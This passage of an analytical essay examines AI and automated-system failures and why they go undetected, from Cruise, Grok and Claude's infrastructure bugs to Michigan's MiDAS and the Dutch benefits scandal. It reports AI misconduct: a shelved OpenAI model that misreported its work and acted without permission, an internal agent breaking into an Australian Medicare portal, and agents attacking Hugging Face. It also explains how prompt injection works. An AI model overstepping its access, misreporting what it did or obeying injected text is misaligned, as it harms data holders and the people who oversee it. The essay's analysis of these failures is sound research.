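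A pilot could have looked like a success if officials had measured it by the money it recovered. Comparing a hundred of the calculated debts with real payslips would have exposed the error, but the officials who had read the legal advice already knew that the method was doubtful.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had a fault that was much harder to foresee. In December 2022, Cruise and Waymo asked California's utilities regulator for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. In January 2023, the city's transport agencies asked the regulator to allow a gradual expansion instead. The fire department recorded more than 50 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work, and its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were "not ready for prime time".

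On 10 August the commissioners approved both requests by three votes to one. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over (Fortune, 2024). The car dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

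Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software and estimated in its recall notice that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly five million miles without a driver by then. Even at a rate of one per 10 million miles, there was a 61% chance of driving that far without such a crash. Additional ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault in time. A deliberate test with a dummy under the car might have revealed it. A slower expansion would have left the fault in place but exposed fewer people to it.

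Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with the authorities. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the firm found that employees had not intentionally deceived regulators. The employees had tried to show officials a video of the whole event, but it kept freezing because of a poor internet connection, and they did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Luu, a commentator who summarised the review, notes that Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things.

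The review became less reassuring in November 2024, when Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

### Deadlines, rivals and the burden of proof

Repeated success can make a known danger seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters had shown unexpected damage on earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers came to accept more damage. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's rules.

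The shuttle had returned safely from 24 missions, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with losing about one flight in eight. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official investigation, NASA managers put the risk at about one in 100,000. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers disputed their data, and the company's own managers then overruled them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. The burden of proof matters most when data are scarce, because neither side can prove its claim and the side that has to do so loses. Testers who felt that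 the GPT-4o update was slightly off were in a similar position, because user ratings were favourable. In San Francisco, Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, said the regulator did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but voted to expand the driverless service.

But putting the whole burden of proof on the developer also has a drawback. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause fewer deaths than American drivers do. Collecting that evidence requires putting many cars on the road. If the cars are safer, waiting for proof also leads to deaths they would have prevented. This is a good reason to expand deployment step by step, but a weak reason to release the cars widely without those steps.

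Deadlines and competition make it harder to wait for evidence that a system is ready. A delay hurts the company immediately, since it may lose customers to a rival, while much of the harm from a failure comes later and falls on other people, such as pedestrians or benefit claimants. Development often runs late and testing comes last, so a fixed release date leaves less time for testing.

### Shorter tests, a changed pledge and a shelved model

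In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, o3, for safety, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation does speed up existing tests, but finding an unexpected capability may still take months.

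Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had implied from 2023 that it would pause development if it couldn't keep the risks of its models acceptably low. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The company also said that governments had been slow to act and that some safeguards would be hard for any company to achieve alone.

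Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The document concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risks.

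Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think that the new policy makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they nonetheless came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under its old pledge, which had an escape clause for cases in which competitors did not take equivalent precautions. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, although it largely assesses itself.

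Anthropic's argument depends on whether one company can slow down without giving up its position. OpenAI's conduct later that year suggests that a delay of weeks is possible. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, days after Anthropic insisted that it did not itself need to slow down. By late September, both companies were calling for a slower pace across the industry.

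On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing tasks without help. However, it was less honest than the previous version about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and preventing "laziness", or giving up too easily. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

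OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that fell short in its own tests is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release even under commercial pressure. The decision was easier than a long pause would have been, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. OpenAI ran the tests and set the passing standard itself, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether another company would have released it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay had lasted about seven weeks.

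### Do warnings predict failures?

After a disaster, investigators usually find somebody who warned about it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out consider that outcome more likely than people who don't, even when they try to ignore what they know. This hindsight bias makes old warnings look clearer than they were, which is a reason to be cautious about the early signals before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

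Warnings also precede some launches that go well. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The San Francisco vote is a closer comparison, because city officials raised much the same objections to Cruise and Waymo, mainly that their cars blocked traffic and fire engines. The officials were partly right about Waymo, whose cars did block traffic in the 2025 power cut. The company has otherwise done well. Its researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The officials' objections did not cover the fault that injured the pedestrian in October 2023.

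To find out how predictive warnings are, researchers would have to compare launches with and without them, including the successful ones that incident databases leave out. Suppose that 20 out of 200 launches fail, and that somebody had warned against 16 of those 20. Half of the successful launches also had a warning:

| | Failed | Went well | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 90 | 15% |
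| No warning | 4 | 90 | 4% |

In this example, launches with a warning fail more than three times as often as those without one, though most launches with a warning still succeed. If 144 of the 180 successful launches, rather than 90, had a warning, the failure rate would be 10% with or without a warning, so warnings would not help predict failure. An investigator who studied only the 20 failures would find the same 16 warnings in both cases.

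Even a complete count could underestimate the number of good warnings, because some warnings prevent the failures they predict. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 to test it further, after finding that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. If that launch turns out well, the concern may have been exaggerated or the extra work may have helped. Nobody will learn what a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have done.

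The comparison therefore needs a record of each warning made before launch, the harm it predicted, and any changes the company made in response. Researchers who judge the warnings should not know how the launches turned out. Companies already have much of this material in test reports and internal messages. A regulator could require them to file unresolved objections before every major release, and open the files a year later whether or not anything went wrong.

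## How much is due to ordinary software faults or to hostile users?

A model that passed every test before release can still give bad answers because of a fault in the software or hardware around it, or because users deliberately provoke them. Public incident collections are a poor guide to how often either happens, since journalists can see a bad answer but can't inspect the server that produced it. The companies that run these systems keep better records, and researchers have analysed some of them.

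### Faults around the model

Microsoft's cloud services run OpenAI's GPT models, among others, for business customers. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, used the company's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They gathered hundreds of thousands of incidents for general statistics, then read a much smaller set of serious incidents whose records explained the cause in detail. Company policy kept them from publishing exact numbers. They gave each serious incident one root cause:

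| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | A faulty processor produces gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers run too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | The software accepts a badly formatted dataset and passes it on |
| Customer's use | 14.1% | A customer's faulty query overloads the service |
| Operating error | 12.7% | Staff use an expired password or key |

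The two coders agreed very well on these causes (a kappa of 0.93), probably because engineers had already written down what went wrong. However, the reported figure is the best of several rounds.

None of the five categories is a fault in the model, partly because of the method. A single invented fact in an answer rarely becomes a serious service incident, and the list of causes had no category for one that did. But 14.5% of the serious incidents showed up mainly as invalid output, such as poor answers or a malfunctioning content filter, and many of these would have looked to users like the model's mistakes.

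People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. A monitor can easily detect a server that stops responding, but it can miss a bad answer that arrives on time and in the right format. The monitors also raised more false alarms for generative AI, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

Repairs to AI services took about 1.7 times as long as repairs to other services. Engineers solved 54.7% of the other services' incidents with improvised fixes, but only 22.4% of the AI incidents. This difference doesn't explain the whole delay, because AI repairs took longer for every type of fix. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so some of these differences may have shrunk since 2024.

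How engineers fixed a fault is also a poor guide to its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers changed the code in only 7.6%, because rolling back to an earlier version is usually quicker.

### Faults between components

Many products now combine a language model with a search index, outside tools and a program that coordinates them. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, sorted 150 incidents in such systems by where the failure began:

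- **Retrieval** (38 incidents): the search component finds outdated or irrelevant documents.
- **Generation** (31): the model invents facts or returns the wrong format.
- **Tools** (29): an outside service responds slowly or changes its data format.
- **Orchestration** (28): the coordinating program gets stuck, for example by repeating a failed step forever.
- **Integration** (24): two components interpret the same data differently.

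At one company, a scheduled job changed the method for converting documents into numbers for the search component to compare. Nobody updated the method for users' questions, so the two no longer matched. The search component still returned documents, but most were irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its automatic checks. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

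The sample is narrow. Of the 150 reports, 97 came from 12 open-source projects, mostly from two of them, and the other 53 came from a few companies. Paul and Nandy included only systems with at least two interacting components and left out most incidents that began with an outside outage. They also note that generation failures often stem from poor retrieval, which makes their two largest categories hard to separate.

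One of their examples can't have happened as described. They blame lost results on a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but Python and TypeScript, the two languages involved, store both values as the same number.

Their experiments are better evidence that such faults can cause failures. They built a system with six components, planted 23 different faults in it and ran each scenario 100 times. A single fault spread to an average of 3.8 components, or 0.4 when the system automatically cut off a failing component. The experiments don't measure how common such faults are.

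Two studies that Paul and Nandy summarise also point to causes outside the model. Yu and colleagues (2026) attributed 45.7% of 705 user-reported failures of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen to the models' environment and infrastructure. Ranganathan and colleagues (2025) traced 60% of 156 serious incidents to the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model.

### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, and some suspected the company of lowering quality to save money at busy times. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) denies this and attributes the problems to three infrastructure bugs.

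The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software mistakenly sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle very long texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Once a user reached a wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than the average suggests.

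The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with one type of chip. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to its probability. The wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain Thai characters.

The third bug was a latent fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It had been hidden for months by a workaround that engineers added in December 2024, after noticing that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and removed the workaround. This exposed the compiler fault, and a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

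The same request could fail once and then work, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Because the bugs overlapped, users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Fixing one bug would not have stopped the complaints, so engineers could have wrongly concluded that they had fixed the wrong thing.

Anthropic had run its usual tests and tried changes on small groups first. It says the tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly. Its score will typically vary by about 1.8 percentage points by chance. A bug that ruins 0.8% of answers lowers the score by only about 0.6 points, too little to notice. In the worst hour, the drop could have been almost 13 points, but only a test on the live system would have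 shown it. Anthropic has promised to run such tests continuously.

Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, so they struggled to reproduce the failures. They could confirm the third bug only on Haiku 3.5 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Anthropic's account is more credible because it is detailed and unflattering, but no outsider has the records to check it.

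### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a similar problem with old code in 2012. Its automated order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades and signalled the function to stop, without testing whether the function still worked.

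In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its eight servers over several days. The new code reused a switch that had once activated the old function. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which no longer stopped when it should. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

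Installing the code in stages didn't help, because the fault was on the server the technician had missed and the switch wasn't used until 1 August. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The leftover code, the reused switch, the missed server and the lack of an automatic stop combined to cause the loss. Fixing any one of them would have prevented or greatly reduced it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

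### How hostile users set off failures

Users can make a system fail by persuading it, without touching its code. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and a chatbot usually can't verify who a user is or whether a story is true. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a metal cube. It also sold goods below cost without any persuasion, so users caused only some of its failures.

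When thousands of people coordinate to provoke a system and share what works, they will find a weakness much faster than a small team of testers. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler (Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)). Microsoft withdrew Tay and apologised, blaming "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" but also admitting a "critical oversight" of its own.

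In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to use the system. This works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. Developers can filter some attacks. Microsoft's engineers, for example, added code that removes invisible characters from requests, which a model can read even though people can't see them.

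Neither of the two large engineering studies can show how often attackers are involved. In Paul and Nandy's sample, three types of failure that could involve an attacker each account for 4% of incidents, but the researchers don't report how many did. Chen and colleagues have a category for incorrect use by customers, which need not be hostile. The misuse figures from the public collections don't show this either, because they mostly count people who use a working system to harm others.

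### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts that mention it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In one reply reported by CBS News, it named Hitler as the right person to deal with "anti-white hate".

xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software that feeds posts to Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally added outdated instructions to those Grok normally received. It stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off on X.

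xAI then ran experiments to find out which of the added lines had caused the behavior, and named three. These were instructions not to be afraid "to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said that together they made Grok follow the earlier posts in a conversation, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

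On this account, the failure required both the faulty instructions and the users' posts. On an ordinary thread about cooking, the same instructions might have produced nothing worse than a rude joke. xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in the full statement reproduced on the page *groks instructies*. That is true in the sense that nobody had changed the model. But the model's compliance was also a cause, because a model that refused to praise Hitler whatever its instructions would not have failed this way.

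The explanation leaves some doubts. Engadget reports that some of the offensive posts came without any prompting, which Grok's imitation of users doesn't easily explain. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that a few days earlier, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's experiments could have separated the effect of that change from that of the outdated lines, but the company published only its conclusions. It tests new models and the complete bot before release, but didn't say whether the 7 July update had gone through those tests.

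The episode also affected the next version, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes.

### Are hostile users a cause or a condition?

Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts part of the blame on users. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, asked in the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) whether the posts came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that had been flawed all along.

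By the counterfactual test, hostile users are plainly a cause of some failures. Tay would not have praised Hitler that day if nobody had baited it. But if only the particular people who baited it had been absent, others would soon have taken their place. Suppose that each user has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to provoke a chatbot on any given day, independently of the others. With ten million users, the developer should expect an average of ten attempts a day, and a day without any about once in 60 years.

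The developer of a popular public product should treat hostile users much as an engineer treats wind. Wind can be a cause of a bridge's collapse, but it isn't the full explanation unless the storm was extraordinary. Hostile users can likewise be a cause of a failure, but because they are foreseeable, the developer could have prepared for them, and a missing defence was a latent condition.

The comparison with wind is weaker for attacks that need rare skill, inside knowledge or months of work. Removing one capable group might prevent the harm for years, so catching the attackers may be the best remedy. Unlike wind, attackers also adapt to defences, and they can be morally and legally responsible for what they do, though this doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility.

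Engineers often treat an incident as both a software fault and an attack. When a malicious user got around a limit on the size of requests to one of Microsoft's services, engineers blocked the user and made the service enforce the limit.

### Demonstrated attacks and recorded harms

Researchers regularly show that they can make AI systems misbehave, while the public collections contain far fewer harms from such attacks. Some people conclude that the danger is exaggerated, and others that the records miss most of it. The two kinds of evidence measure different things:

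recorded harms = uses × share with an attack × share of attacks that succeed × share of successes that cause harm × share of harms that become public

Attacks can succeed 20% of the time in a demonstration and still lead to only one recorded harm. Suppose people use a system ten million times and one use in 100,000 involves an attack, for a total of 100 attacks. If 20% succeed, 10% of the successes cause harm, and half of those harms become public, the expected number of recorded harms is one. The demonstration estimates only the success rate, while an incident database includes only the harms that became public.

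An attack's success rate in a demonstration may not match its success rate in real use. Researchers can try many versions of an attack and report the best one, which exaggerates how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They may also attack a system without the filters and access limits that protect the real product. But they usually stop after a limited number of attempts, while a determined criminal can keep trying.

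Incident records capture public pranks more reliably than hidden attacks. A prank on a public chatbot is almost certain to become known, because the prankster posts the screenshot. Someone who uses prompt injection to steal data has every reason to hide it, and the victim may see only an ordinary-looking answer. Even collections that separate incidents with an attacker from those without, as ROGUE-AI does for AI agents, can count only the attacks that somebody noticed.

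The balance can also shift quickly when a system gains access to a customer's email or bank account, because a successful attack can then do much more harm, even if the success rate in tests hasn't changed. A low number of past harms is therefore reassuring only for systems with similar access and similarly motivated attackers.

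## Why do failures go unnoticed and uncorrected for so long?

Unlike a server crash, a wrong decision by an AI system can go unnoticed because it looks like a correct one. When staff send a letter that wrongly accuses someone of fraud, they see a plausible amount and no error message. Such failures can last for days even in systems that engineers monitor, like the search component that returned irrelevant documents for nine days. In decisions about benefits, credit or medical care, they can last for years because the organisation may never learn what the right decision would have been.

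### Refusals that hide their own errors

A lender finds out that a loan was bad when the borrower stops paying, which may take years, but never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes, or labels, are available. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that bail decisions have the same problem, because judges learn whether released defendants reoffend but not whether detained ones would have. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

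*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing outcomes that exist but haven't been observed from those that never come to exist. If doctors send a patient home untested, the patient still either has heart disease or doesn't, and a later test could show which. If a lender refuses a loan, the applicant never gets to repay it or default, so there is no repayment record to find.

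Missing outcome data can make a poor system look excellent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a heart condition. A model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. Doctors give the definitive test to everyone the model flagged but to only a tenth of the other 850, and find four of the 40 cases it missed. Among the tested patients, the model seems to have caught 60 of 64 cases, or 94%, but it caught only 60 of all 100, or 60%. Medical researchers call this effect verification bias and have studied it since at least 1983.

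Retraining doesn't solve the problem if the new data come only from accepted people. In a simplified example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, everyone the model accepts turns out well, so retraining on them pushes the model as far as it can go in the direction it had already taken. Statisticians can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents, but only if it includes at least a few of them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such methods often fail here, and suggest using cases where human experts consistently make the same decision. This helps only if the experts are right, and experts throughout a profession can make the same mistake.

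A lender can check its refusals more directly by approving a few of the people it would normally refuse, chosen at random. If it refuses 400 applicants and 320 of them would have repaid, lending to a random 20 should produce about 16 good loans and four bad ones. The lender loses money on the four and learns that most of its refusals are mistakes. A court can't release defendants at random so easily, and an insurer that has stopped paying for a patient's care can't find out how the patient would have done if it had continued.

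### From onset to correction

Detection lag is the time between the start of a failure and its recognition by someone able to act on it. A failure typically passes through five stages:

- **Onset**: the system starts to go wrong.
- **First signal**: evidence of the failure appears, such as a complaint or an odd entry in a log.
- **Recognition**: someone who can act understands what the evidence means.
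- **Disclosure**: that person or organisation tells the people affected, or a regulator.
- **Correction**: somebody stops the failure and repairs the harm.

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The dates below come from the timeline of government emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

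| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | about 19 September | 92 |

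Evidence of the breach probably existed from the first day, since OpenAI later found it in its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI began reviewing those records after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became known, so the 54 days passed mostly because it hadn't looked. It then waited another 29 days before writing to an address meant for security tips from the public.

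OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company's response "was not good enough" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and now thought it better to share partial information. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

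That last admission matters most for counting such incidents, because only OpenAI had found the evidence and no law required it to report what it found. An Australian government review has since made 18 proposals, including mandatory reporting within fixed deadlines (Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*). The cabinet accepted the review in full, but companies can still choose whether to report until parliament passes the planned law (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*).

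A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days after the company noticed the problem, but not the 54 days before. Monitoring could shorten that earlier delay. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

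### Appeals as a detector

Recourse is a usable way for an affected person to have a decision explained, reviewed and corrected. It protects the individual and gives the organisation information that its records lack. A claimant knows which weeks she worked, and a patient knows whether he can climb the stairs at home. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot, which is how the airline learned that its chatbot contradicted company policy.

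How much an organisation learns about its errors depends on how many people complain. If it makes 100,000 adverse decisions in a year, 5,000 of them are wrong, and 2% of the people wronged appeal and win, then only 100 of the errors surface. A manager who counts successful appeals would put the error rate at 0.1% instead of 5%. If 50 reviewers share the work, each sees about two successful appeals a year, so probably none of them notices a pattern, and the failure can go unrecognised long after the first successful appeal.

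Checking a random sample is a much better way to measure the error rate than counting appeals. In a random sample of 400 decisions, staff would expect to find about 20 wrong ones, which would put the true rate between 3% and 8%. Appeals are more useful for showing how an error happened. Once staff know that, they can look for every other decision made the same way, including those nobody contested.

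### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Government Technology reports that the system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases as old as 2007. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93% of those were wrong. The agency has acknowledged that it falsely accused about 20,000 people through MiDAS while the system ran without human backup.

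Many people whom Michigan's automated unemployment system accused of fraud had little chance to object. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state unemployment agency had not given them proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the auditor wanted the agency to explain its fraud accusations better.

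The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which people had played some part in the decision. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, although the cases could also have differed in other ways.

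In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with annual income. A human reviewer who accepts the averaged figure will repeat the computer's error.

In August 2017, nearly four years after MiDAS began deciding cases alone, Michigan finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them, roughly 70%, and began refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

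Most of the people who didn't appeal had penalties that the agency itself could not defend. I know of no better evidence against treating silence as acceptance, or assuming that people who don't appeal probably know they are guilty. The reversals don't prove that all of them were innocent. The agency reversed cases that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't, so the 44,000 may include some real fraud.

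Correction took even longer than the review. Bridge Michigan reports a further payment in 2022 and a $78 million contract with Deloitte to replace MiDAS.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents could appeal the tax authority's decisions, but the errors continued. From 2012, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution to childcare costs. It regarded dual nationality as suspicious and stopped parents' allowances without giving reasons (NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020)). A discriminatory algorithm contributed, but officials also applied harsh rules to small mistakes, and better software would not have changed those rules.

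The affair became public in 2018. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a role, and that parents had been powerless to fight back (DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)). An appeal can't reveal an error if the judges accept the rule that produced it.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. At that point, DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) put the number of people labelled as fraudsters at 10,000 or more, and the state had promised each affected family at least €30,000. DutchNews.nl (2026) has since reported more than 33,000 acknowledged families. A second inquiry, into how the scandal could have happened, reported in February 2024. Many parents were then still waiting for effective compensation,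 and one couple was still fighting to get their children back from foster care, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Official reviews have established that the errors in Michigan and the Netherlands happened, but no court has yet decided whether nH Predict made the errors alleged in the dispute over it. The tool projects how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. It was acquired in 2020, when its owner naviHealth was bought by UnitedHealth, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers cover older Americans.

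The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used an AI tool to override doctors and wrongly deny care after hospital stays, and that patients had to pay up to $70,000 themselves to continue treatment (Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*). Citing an investigation by STAT, they also allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's projections. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide.

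The 1% goal, if it existed, could help decide between these accounts. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If staff had to meet the goal for each patient, it is hard to see how the tool was only a guide, but if they only had to meet it on average, individual stays could still have varied widely. Either version of the goal would have made the tool look accurate, because staff would have been fitting stays to its projections.

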